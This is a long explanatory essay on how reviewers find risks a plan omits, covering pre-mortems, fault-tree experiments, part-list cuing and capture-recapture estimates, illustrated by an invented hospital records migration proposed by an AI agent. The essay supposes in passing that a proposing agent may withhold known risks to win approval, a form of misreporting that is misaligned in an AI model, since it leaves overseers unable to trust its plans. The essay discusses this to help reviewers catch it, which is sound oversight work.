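# Pre-mortems, devil's advocacy and red teaming: how reviewers find the risks a plan leaves out

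## Declared risks, omitted risks and the reviewer's task

Pre-mortems, devil's advocacy and red teaming are methods for examining a plan before anyone carries it out. In a pre-mortem, people assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the plan, whatever they believe. A red team is a separate group that challenges the plan or plays its adversary. All three methods address the problem that whoever proposes a plan usually also lists its risks, and may leave some out.

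The *proposer* is the person, team or AI system that writes a plan and asks for its approval. A *reviewer* examines the plan and did not write it. The *approver* decides whether it goes ahead, and may also be the reviewer. A *declared risk* is one that the proposer states in or with the plan. An *omitted risk* is a real risk of the plan that the proposer does not state, for whatever reason. This definition covers only real risks because anyone can think of many ways for a plan to fail. A *valid risk* is one that informed judges or later events confirm as real, and the rest are false alarms. A valid risk need not come true. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing data is a valid risk even if the data survive.

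An organisation still bears the risks that its plan leaves out. Gallop's dissertation *How to Catch a Black Swan* describes unidentified risks as "implicitly assumed and unmanaged", meaning that the organisation accepts them without having decided to. Tyson Browning's *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* describes a question for students of project management: which of two very similar projects is riskier, one with 100 identified risks or one with none? Browning finds that many executives get this backwards in practice and see the project with 100 identified risks as the riskier one. An approver who makes this mistake gives proposers a reason to keep their lists short.

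### Plans that AI agents write

Reviewers now face this problem with AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out actions with software tools, because agents present plans for people to approve. In the "plan mode" of Google's command-line coding tool, the agent reads the code without changing it and then proposes a strategy to the user (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, 2026). xAI offers a similar mode that lasts until the user approves or quits, though the agent can still write files through shell commands while in it. The risks section of a sample plan on an Anthropic course page has one entry: a connected service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new page must store answers for reuse. Users of Magentic-UI, a research interface for a web-browsing agent, can edit the agent's plan before it runs, but Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and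 colleagues saw users miss small but consequential errors in the agent's work (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a setting in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

Some designs assign planning, criticism and action to separate roles. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described an early version called "open agency". Generative models produce several competing proposals, a varied set of critics helps to select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with schedules and budgets. Independent monitoring then guides revisions. This arrangement replaces a single opaque agent that both plans and acts. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice of plan to people, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the proposals. Drexler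 notes that models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles, so the scheme does not by itself guarantee that the critics know anything the planner does not. Drexler also remarks that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, which is a sensible rule, but a well-explained plan can still leave out risks.

In an invented case, a hospital wants to replace its appointment records system, and an AI agent proposes to move the records over a weekend. The agent declares six risks, each with a countermeasure: the move may overrun, some records may arrive corrupted, staff may be unable to log in, the new system may run slowly under load, some old entries may not fit the new format, and staff may need more training than planned. A busy manager could find the list reassuring.

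The agent's list leaves out three risks. The old system also feeds the pharmacy, which uses the appointments to prepare medicines. Both systems may send the same appointment reminders. And the option to roll back to the old system ends on Sunday evening, before the staff return on Monday. This last omission also affects a risk the agent did list, corrupted records. If the agent's countermeasure is to restore the old system, and the first people able to spot a corrupted record arrive on Monday morning, they will be too late to use it.

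### Why risks go missing

A proposer may not know of a risk (*ignorance*), may know the relevant facts without thinking of the risk (*inattention*), or may know of the risk and leave it out (*withholding*). For an AI agent, "knowing" a fact here means only that the fact was in the files the agent read or that the model can supply it when asked.

Ignorance could explain why the pharmacy was left out, if no document the agent could reach mentioned the link. Somebody at the hospital surely knows about it, though, and this seems to be common. According to Browning, investigations of catastrophes and cost overruns commonly find that someone on the project knew a key fact that never reached the top decision makers. Other surprises come from unforeseen interactions between parts that people understood well enough individually. Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, likewise concluded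 that many unidentified project risks could have been identified.

A reader's comment under Browning's essay objects that once an event has happened, it is easy to suppose that someone could have foreseen it. Browning's answer is that in many cases particular people did know at the time. This answers the objection for those cases, but it gives less support to the essay's larger suggestion that "perhaps even most" such surprises were knowable, for which Browning gives no count.

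Inattention is a different failure. The agent may have read that the old system sends reminders and that the new one does too, without connecting the two facts. In people, one well-studied source of such lapses is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own task to go to plan while knowing that similar tasks have usually run late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, traced it to an "internal approach", in which planners focus on the parts of the task in front of them and neglect how similar tasks turned out. A building opens on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery, no freak weather and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely and therefore easy to dismiss, but the chance that at least one occurs can be substantial. With ten independent disturbances at 5% each, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

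Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect on students. Those finishing an honours thesis predicted on average that they needed another 33.9 days, and took 55.5. In another study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of their thoughts concerned their plans and expected progress, and 3% concerned possible problems. This is direct evidence that the students paid little attention to what could go wrong, but Buehler and colleagues found no relation between what students thought about and how accurate their predictions were.

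Telling planners to think about obstacles is not enough either. In the experiments reviewed in *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016), the prompt sometimes lengthened people's predictions and sometimes changed nothing, perhaps because people who want to finish soon dismiss the obstacles they have just named. In the 1994 experiments, observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience, but they overestimated how long the tasks would take.

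Kahneman and Tversky's own remedy was an "external approach", in which planners ask how long such projects usually take. This corrects the forecast but, as they wrote, involves no attempt to identify the particular ways the plan might fail. The hospital might learn from the records of forty earlier migrations that it should expect to finish on Tuesday, but not that it should telephone the pharmacy.

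How much of this carries over to AI is an open question. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that current agents mostly overestimate when forecasting their own running times, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested, all of them now at least a year old, was overconfident about its chances of completing a task. Neither result shows which risks an agent leaves out of a plan.

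No proposer lists every risk, and leaving one out can be an innocent judgment that it is too small to mention or a deliberate tactic. Bent Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for deliberate distortion to achieve a goal, typically approval or funding. Flyvbjerg quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, include risks, along with costs, timeframes and benefits, among the things that institutions misstate to obtain money.

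It is hard to tell from outcomes how often proposers deceive others and how often they deceive themselves, because both lead to low estimates and overruns. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated the question for years and eventually agreed that both happen, with deliberate distortion mattering more as the stakes and organisational pressure rise. Forecasters explaining their own errors mention strategic misrepresentation but not optimism. This doesn't show that optimism is rare, because people are unaware of their own optimism and so could hardly report it.

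The hospital's approver can't tell from the plan whether the agent never came across the rollback deadline, failed to connect it with the staff rota, or left it out because plans with a point of no return tend to get sent back. The cause matters more when someone tries to prevent the next omission. Better documents help when the planner didn't know about a risk. To discourage planners from withholding risks they do know about, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo recommend changing the incentives, for instance by having the proposing and approving institutions share financial responsibility.

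### Checking a list and building one

A reviewer of the hospital plan can check each of the six declared risks by asking whether it is real, how likely it is, how much harm it would do and whether the countermeasure would work. This is worth doing, and might well show that the agent has greatly underestimated the chance of an overrun. But because the check starts from the declared list, nothing in it would lead the reviewer to the pharmacy.

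Or the reviewer can write a separate list of what could go wrong, based on the plan's aim, its steps and whatever the reviewer knows about the hospital, and only then compare it with the agent's six risks. Anything that appears only on the reviewer's list may be an omitted risk, but someone still has to confirm or dismiss it.

Checking a proposer's declared risks does almost nothing to reveal the risks it doesn't know about, since it cannot declare them. A separate list does better only if the people who make it know something the proposer doesn't. Five engineers with the same documents as the agent would probably also miss the pharmacy link, but a pharmacist would find it quickly.

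Risks omitted through inattention are easier for the reviewer to find, because the reviewer can work from the same facts as the proposer and start somewhere else. Someone who follows a single patient through the weekend, rather than a single record, will eventually reach the reminder messages. Checking the declared risks can also help, because a question about one may remind the proposer of another. Asking what happens to queued messages if the move overruns, for example, may bring up the duplicate reminders.

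Checking the risks a proposer declares works least well when the proposer is withholding others, because the proposer has chosen what the reviewer will look at. A reviewer who lists the risks separately does not depend on the proposer's candour, except for facts that only the proposer knows. Even for those, the list gives the reviewer questions to ask. If it includes "when can we no longer go back?", the reviewer can ask the proposer, who must then answer or say something false, both of which are harder than staying silent.

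### What counts as success

Researchers who test review methods measure four different outcomes, and it is easy to take one for another.

The simplest measure is the *number of reasons* people give for why a plan might fail. It is easy to count but not very informative on its own, because thirty reasons for the hospital migration to fail could all be variations on "the move takes too long".

Another is *confidence*, meaning how sure people are that the plan will succeed. A drop is welcome if they were overconfident, but people can become more pessimistic without becoming better informed. Buehler and colleagues also asked the thesis students to predict how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The average prediction rose from 33.9 days to 48.6, much closer to the actual average of 55.5, but the typical error for an individual thesis stayed at about 23 days.

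The measure closest to the reviewer's task is the number of *valid omitted risks* found, but it takes a lot of work because somebody has to judge whether each risk is valid. The online summary *The premortem* describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) in which the researchers counted "quality risks", meaning risks that were both creative and plausible. A judge's view that a risk is plausible is weaker evidence than confirmation by events. However, the scenario came from a historical case, so the risks could also be compared with dangers missed in the original project, which is a firmer test.

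The last measure is the *quality of the resulting plan or decision*. If a reviewer discovers the pharmacy link on Thursday but the migration begins unchanged on Friday evening, the pharmacy will still have no appointments on Monday, even though the review succeeded by the count of valid omitted risks.

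## Why checking a supplied list of risks differs from making one

A reviewer who makes a separate list of risks can write it before or after reading the proposer's. The argument for writing first has four premises:

1. A list directs its readers' attention to what is on it.
2. Readers have trouble seeing what a list leaves out, even when they know it is incomplete.
3. A reviewer who writes first can still read the proposer's list later, but a reviewer who reads first cannot unread it.
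4. The reviewer can think of at least some valid risks that the proposer omitted.

Together, these points support a *blind first pass*, in which reviewers list a plan's risks before they see the declared ones. Reviewers obviously can't unread the declared risks. Whether they can think of omitted risks depends on what they know, as with the pharmacy link. Psychologists have studied how lists affect attention, and their best-known evidence concerns lists of reasons a car might not start.

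### A fault tree with missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to assess hazards that are too new to have accident statistics, such as nuclear power. Someone has to decide which branches to draw, and in 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some are missing. Their later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the design and the figures.

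The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a seventh category for "all other problems". The full tree was shown to 93 people. Another 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged in each category. Everyone was told in the instructions that the branches shown probably did not cover all the possibilities.

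Leaving starter faults off a diagram does not make them less common. So the group with the pruned tree should have given "all other problems" as much as the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and "other" combined. They gave it far less. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
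|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Lay people | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned the rest to the branches they could see. Removing the starting, ignition and mischief branches, for example, raised the battery's share among lay people from 26.4% to 43.2%. Because the "should" figures come from other people's estimates for the full tree rather than from garage records, the experiment tests whether people's judgments are consistent, not whether they are right about cars.

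It seems a little harsh of Slovic and colleagues to describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave the three branches 38.1 percentage points. Those who saw the pruned tree moved 15.5 of those points, or 41%, into "other", while lay people with the same pruned tree moved 16%. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, but later work supports it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they too failed to adjust fully for what was missing.

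A second study by the original researchers repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. Browning's executives similarly thought a project with no identified risks was safer than one with a hundred. A short list can make a whole plan look safer, as well as hide particular dangers.

### Why people underrate what is missing

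The original explanation was that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". People judge how common a cause is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call *availability*, and a printed branch comes to mind more easily than one that has been removed.

Two other explanations would worry reviewers less. Someone who thinks of a jammed starter motor, but finds no branch for the starting system, might count it under "battery", and so would have thought of the cause but put it in an odd place. Or people might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations alongside availability. They studied how people generate causes separately from how people sort them into categories, and they varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree. They concluded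 that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous categories made the estimates worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove the ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. If that holds for plans, warning reviewers not to trust the proposer will do little by itself to help them see the gaps.

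*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers a rival explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. They start "other" at a seventh on the full tree, which has seven categories, and at a quarter on a pruned tree with four, whatever "other" has to cover. Across five studies, estimates leaned towards equal shares. The bias was weaker when people knew the subject well, but top experts in decision analysis showed it too. The paper argues that availability, ambiguous categories and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants cannot fully explain this. A preregistered replication of related work, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, also found support for the effect but reported that it depended on context more than expected.

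A tendency to split the total evenly probably doesn't fully explain the lay people's car results. If people split it exactly evenly, the three branches missing from the pruned tree plus "other" would get four sevenths, or 57%, on the full tree. On the pruned tree, "other" would get a quarter, a fall of 32 points. Among lay people the share fell by 33 points on one pruned tree and 38 on the other, even though they weren't splitting evenly, since those with the full tree gave the battery about five times as much as mischief. The most likely additional explanation is availability, meaning that the missing causes never came to mind. The mechanics' share fell by 23 points, which a strong enough pull towards equal shares could produce alone.

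Under one account, missing causes don't come to mind, so a reviewer won't write them down. Under the other, people only spread their percentages too evenly, so a hospital reviewer might still name the duplicate reminders when asked, but would underrate the chance of trouble from something unlisted.

### Hints that get in the way

Because the fault-tree experiments asked for percentages, they can't show directly that a list stops people from thinking of further items. Memory experiments come closer to showing this. When people learn a list of words and later see some of them as hints, they often recall fewer of the others than people who get no hints. This is the *part-list cuing effect*, as defined in Loterre, an online scientific thesaurus, though hints sometimes help.

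Recalling memorised words is an imperfect stand-in for listing a plan's risks, which nobody has memorised in advance. In *Part-set Cuing in Option Generation*, Del Missier and Terpini (2009) used a task nearer to a reviewer's, in which people had to think up options. Participants did significantly worse when the researchers showed them some potential options as cues. A further experiment found the same in older adults. Two more gave results compatible with *inhibition*, in which bringing some items to mind suppresses others. If inhibition is the cause, a reviewer who reads the declared risks and then sets them aside may not get the lost ideas back straight away, which is a reason to write one's own list before reading the one supplied.

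*Fixation* is a related tendency, in which people who have seen one answer keep producing variations on it. A reviewer who has just read that the new hospital system may run slowly under load could easily add three more ways for it to be slow and still not think of the pharmacy.

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers find more valid risks missing from the proposer's list if they write their own before reading it. There is fairly good evidence that people focus on what a list includes and overlook what it omits, but applying that evidence to plan review is a modest inference.

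### Estimating what both lists miss

Reviewers can also use two lists made separately to estimate how many risks are on neither. Biologists use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They might catch 50 fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch 40 fish and find that 10 have marks. The second catch contains a fifth of the marked fish, so if it also contains a fifth of all the fish, the lake holds 200.

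For risks, let n1 be the number of valid risks on the proposer's list, n2 the number on the reviewer's, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The reviewer found a fraction m / n1 of the proposer's risks. If the reviewer found the same fraction of all the risks, then m / n1 = n2 / N, which rearranges to:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Since the early 1990s, software engineers have had several inspectors read the same design document or code separately, then used the overlap between the faults they report to estimate how many faults remain. A manager can use this estimate to decide whether another inspection is worthwhile.

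Suppose the hospital reviewer's blind list has six valid risks: four of the agent's six, plus the duplicate reminders and the rollback deadline. The estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. The two lists contain eight different risks, which leaves one unseen. In this invented case that is correct, because both lists omit the pharmacy link. But if the reviewer had also thought of one more of the agent's risks, the estimate would have been 6 × 7 / 5 = 8.4, leaving only 0.4 of a risk unseen. Lists this short give only a very rough estimate.

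### When two reviewers miss the same things

Longer lists reduce the effect of chance, but they leave a more serious problem. Say a plan has 100 real risks, and the proposer and the reviewer each find 70. Suppose first that their finds are independent, so the reviewer is equally likely to find a risk whether or not the proposer found it. The reviewer then finds 70% of the proposer's 70, which is 49. The estimate is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100, which is correct. Together the lists hold 91 risks, and both parties miss the other 9.

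Now suppose that they tend to find the same risks. Let p be the proposer's chance of finding a risk and q the reviewer's. Score each risk 1 if the proposer misses it and 0 otherwise, and do the same for the reviewer. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss the risk, so the average of that product is the chance of a joint miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the averages are 1 − p and 1 − q. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, which for scores of 0 and 1 are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). So:

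chance that both miss = (1 − p)(1 − q) + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The correlation is the same for finds as for misses, so the overlap grows by the same amount as the joint misses. When p and q are both 0.7, that amount is 0.21 × r. With a correlation of 0.6 it comes to 12.6 risks in every 100, which raises the overlap from 49 to 61.6 and the joint misses from 9 to 21.6. (The fractions are averages over many such plans.)

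| Correlation between finds | Risks on both lists | Risks both miss | Estimated total | Unseen risks the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 55.3 | 15.3 | 88.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 61.6 | 21.6 | 79.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the number of unseen risks increases but the estimate of that number falls. At a correlation of 0.6, an approver would conclude that about one risk remained when more than twenty did. This happens because two parties with the same blind spots agree a great deal, and the formula gives a low estimate of the remaining risks when agreement is high.

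Engineers call a physical version of this problem a *common-mode failure*, in which one event disables several systems that were meant to be independent. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Reviewers might similarly miss the same risks because they read the same documents, had the same training or, if they are AI models, make similar errors.

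Parties can also miss the same risks without sharing anything, because some risks are harder to find than others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 risks are easy and each party has a 90% chance of finding each one, while the other 40 are hard and the chance is 40%. Each party still finds 70 on average. Even if they work completely independently on every risk, they will both miss the same 15 or so, but the formula will put that number at only about 4. The formula therefore works only if the parties work separately and the risks that are hard for one are no harder than average for the other.

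A reviewer who finds fewer risks can be the better choice if their findings are independent of the proposer's. In the 100-risk example, a reviewer who finds 80 risks, but whose findings have a correlation of 0.6 with the proposer's, leaves 17 that both miss, compared with 12 for a reviewer who finds only 60 independently. The hospital might do better with a pharmacist who knows little about databases than with an excellent second database engineer.

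### What else the estimate assumes

Risks are harder to count than fish because people can divide them in different ways. If the agent writes "staff may be unable to log in" and the reviewer writes "nobody has tested the night shift's passwords", someone has to decide whether these match. The more generously risks are matched, the higher m is and the lower the estimate. It is best to set the matching rule before anyone knows what estimate it will produce.

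False alarms also distort the total. If the reviewer lists ten imaginary risks that the proposer never mentioned, they raise n2 without raising m, so the formula overestimates the number of unseen risks. Someone has to check which risks are valid before counting. Both lists must cover the same version of the plan, since a revision may remove some risks and add others.

A proposer who withholds risks can defeat the method. If the proposer declares only risks that any reviewer would find anyway, every declared risk appears on the reviewer's list and m equals n1. The formula then gives N = n2, which implies that the reviewer found every risk. Withholding risks at random would do less damage, because the share of declared risks that the reviewer finds would still be a fair estimate of the share found overall, but people who hide risks deliberately seldom choose them at random.

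For these reasons the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. A small overlap between two long lists of valid risks suggests that many more have yet to be found. If the overlap is large, the lists may be nearly complete or their makers may think alike, and an approver can't tell which from the count. The count is useless to an approver if the reviewer read the declared risks before writing their own list, because some of the overlap may be copied.

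### Does a blind first pass waste the proposer's knowledge?

Proposers often know their plans better than anyone else. A reviewer who ignores the agent's list will spend time rediscovering that migrations overrun, and may never think of the old entries that don't fit the new format, which the agent could spot because it had read the database. A supplied list can also help people consider causes they would otherwise overlook. People who saw the full fault tree attributed a share of failures to the starting system, which people who saw a pruned tree largely failed to do.

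A blind first pass only delays reading the proposer's list. This objection would be strong if the reviewer threw that list away. After writing their own list, the reviewer reads the agent's six risks, checks each one, and adds any others that those six bring to mind. The review therefore keeps everything the proposer declared. The extra time goes to duplicates, which are useful because the estimate depends on them.

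Looking for risks before seeing the author's list still takes extra effort, which may not be justified for a small change that anyone can reverse in a minute. The first pass also can't be completely blind, because a plan's steps often reveal what its author was worried about. The reviewer can see from a line such as "copy each record twice and compare the copies" that the agent has thought about corruption. Removing every such line would also remove facts that the reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer can't ask whether Sunday evening is too early to give up the old system without knowing that the plan gives it up then.

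## The pre-mortem: assuming that the plan has failed

A reviewer who lists risks before reading the proposer's list has to think of them unaided, and "what could go wrong?" is a fairly weak prompt. The psychologist Gary Klein suggests telling people that the plan has already failed and asking them to explain why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with a medical post-mortem, which teaches everyone something but comes too late to help the patient. The method relies on *prospective hindsight*, imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why.

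### Klein's procedure

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of seeming impolitic.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. Nobody repeats a reason, and they continue until they have recorded them all.
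5. After the session, the project manager goes through the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex in South Carolina, tried the procedure soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes how they run it. The facilitator asks people to picture a failure so bad that former teammates avoid each other's eyes in the street. People then write down reasons for the failure in silence. This can last 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing. People read out one reason at a time because a first speaker who read a whole list might leave the next with nothing to say. Once every reason is on the wall, the group discusses them freely and works out a countermeasure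 for each. Each person can then place three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most.

McDermott (2023), writing for the US research organisation MITRE, advises leaders to push people past stock answers such as "budget" or "time". McDermott also suggests ending with two minutes for everyone to write down what they could personally do to make a fiasco less likely.

For the hospital migration, the leader might gather two database engineers, a ward nurse, a receptionist and a pharmacist. After describing the weekend's steps, the leader would ask them to imagine that it is three weeks later and the hospital is back to paper. The pharmacist might write "nobody sent us Monday's appointments", which the engineers probably would not think of, however vividly they imagined the failure.

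Klein gives two real examples. One project was to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the other example, a senior executive saw that a research team would not have time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

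These are the inventor's own success stories, so they are weak evidence that the method works in general. They do fit Browning's observation that someone on a project often already knows the key fact. In both cases the pre-mortem gave that person a chance to mention it.

### What the procedure combines

Klein's procedure has at least four separable ingredients, and most trials test them as a bundle.

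In a pre-mortem, the leader states that the plan has failed, so nobody spends the meeting arguing about how likely failure is. People also start from the failure and work back to its causes, instead of following the plan's steps forward. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, report the organisational theorist Karl Weick's explanation of why this might help. If people treat a future event as past, they can picture at least one way it came about, and this may remind them of similar events they have lived through.

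Private writing keeps the most talkative people from choosing the subject, and it lets each participant list reasons before hearing anyone else's. But the rule against repeating reasons then hides how many people thought of the same risk separately. A leader who collects the papers before anyone reads aloud could use that overlap in a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of risks, including those nobody listed. The estimate would probably be too low, because teammates tend to miss the same risks.

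Finally, the announcement makes it acceptable to criticise the plan. Someone who names a weakness in an ordinary planning meeting may look disloyal, but in a pre-mortem they are doing what the leader asked. EFCOG recommends holding the session early in a project because people feel less guilty about naming risks before colleagues have invested much work.

These ingredients help with different reasons that plans leave out risks. Licence to criticise should help when team members are keeping a known risk to themselves. It helps much less when a proposer wants approval, because they can write down a few harmless reasons. Backward explanation might help with inattention. None of the four supplies a fact that nobody present knows, so the leader has to invite different people to get it. EFCOG suggests adding "wild card" members, who have broad experience but no direct connection to the project.

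Unlike a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons leaves the outcome open and gives half the page to reasons for going ahead. A pre-mortem also differs from a worst-case analysis, in which people ask how bad things could get. For the hospital, the worst case might be the permanent loss of every record. Knowing this helps people decide how many backups to make, but a list of extreme outcomes may omit ordinary causes of failure, such as a Sunday deadline that nobody compared with the staff rota.

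The word "spectacularly" may lead people to overlook smaller problems. Duplicate reminder messages would annoy patients and waste the receptionists' morning, but they wouldn't force a hospital back to paper, so people explaining a disaster may not mention them. A reviewer could run a second round in which people imagine that the plan merely disappointed everyone.

### What the 30% figure measured

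Klein's article cites one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that prospective hindsight increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". If so, there would be good evidence that pre-mortems help reviewers find valid risks, which is what reviewers most want.

Jason Collins's online summary, *The premortem*, gives a different account of the same experiments. Mitchell and colleagues asked some people to imagine that an event had definitely happened and others to consider that it might. The first group gave about 30% more reasons for the event. On this account, the increase came from certainty, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

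Collins points out the discrepancy with Klein's wording, and Collins's version is easier to believe. An imaginary event has no actual causes, so nobody could check whether a reason given for it was correct. The figure therefore applies to the number of reasons, the weakest of the four outcomes.

Klein's stronger reading has spread, changing slightly with each repetition. EFCOG says the pre-mortem increases the ability to identify risks by "up to 30%". CUNY's textbook chapter *Perform a Project “Premortem” to Fix Problems Before They Happen* extends the claim to reasons for successes as well as failures. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which would make the pre-mortem a forecasting method. All three attribute the figure to the 1989 research.

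Rollier and Turner did measure quality, although their planners imagined success rather than failure. They recruited 64 people with an average of 20 years' business experience and gave each two planning tasks about small technology companies. In one task, the planners read scenarios of the future and wrote a strategy for it. In the other, they imagined that the scenarios lay in the past and reconstructed the strategy that had made the company succeed. They wrote 11% more planning statements when looking back (15.0 on average) than when looking forward (13.5).

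Two retired corporate planners then rated all 128 plans on 18 questions about quality, without being told which kind of scenario had produced each plan. The ratings did not differ significantly on any of the questions. According to the paper's abstract, however, the retrospective plans got higher ratings overall. This seems to refer to another measure, in which the judges gave each statement up to ten points and the points were added up, so a plan with more statements collected more points. The average per statement did not differ. The number of statements specific enough to carry out did not differ either, which suggests that some of the extra ones were too vague to use.

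The two judges agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.35, so the ratings could have missed a modest improvement. Planners who wrote mostly in the past tense, as if they had adopted the imagined standpoint, got better ratings on some questions for their retrospective plans. But they had also scored higher than the others when looking forward, so they may have been better or more diligent planners.

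The pre-mortem has not consistently produced more reasons for failure than a worst-case exercise. When 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own groups' plans for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. The second comparison is more relevant to a reviewer because the plan was unfamiliar. In both comparisons, the categories of reasons also differed between methods, so a reviewer with time for both might gain something from each.

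### Lower confidence in the plan

Several trials measured people's confidence that a plan would work. *The premortem* describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 university students, split across five conditions, assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Confidence fell about twice as far among students who imagined that the plan had failed as among those who listed pros and cons or only cons.

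Students in the cons-only group also looked only for faults, so the larger drop in confidence in the pre-mortem group must come from something else in the exercise. The researchers attribute it to the combination of treating failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. They may have found better solutions, or their confidence may have risen more only because it had fallen further.

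In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott used a much smaller plan, an email telling students to change their passwords within five days of a possible security breach or lose access to the network. Fifty-three students either imagined that the plan had completely failed, imagined that it had completely succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the pre-mortem group, by a margin that psychologists would normally call large (0.81 standard deviations). However, neither comparison group was asked what might go wrong, so the result does not show that a pre-mortem does more than simply asking that question.

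A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group. That is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who works alone, but with so few students the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the change of procedure led to "better idea generation". This goes beyond their data, because they measured confidence and understanding and left the quality of the reasons for future work.

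Confidence also has a problem as a measure, because people may become less confident in any plan after explaining how it failed. A pre-mortem would then make a good plan look worse too. The evidence for pre-mortems would be stronger if confidence fell sharply for a bad plan and hardly at all for a sound one, but neither of these two trials could show that because each used a single plan.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) describe four studies with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Especially when compared with people who imagined doing well, they became less confident, but as a side effect they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such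 as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

In all four studies people were explaining their own failures, so they had a motive to blame something other than themselves. Planners who run a pre-mortem on their own plan have the same motive. The hospital's engineers might write that the supplier let them down and leave out that they never tested the rollback. An outside reviewer has less reason to protect the planners and may be less likely to do this, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test reviewers.

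### Whether the extra risks are good ones

The best evidence that pre-mortems find better risks comes from Gallop and Bischoff's experiment on "quality risks". *The premortem* sets out its design. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

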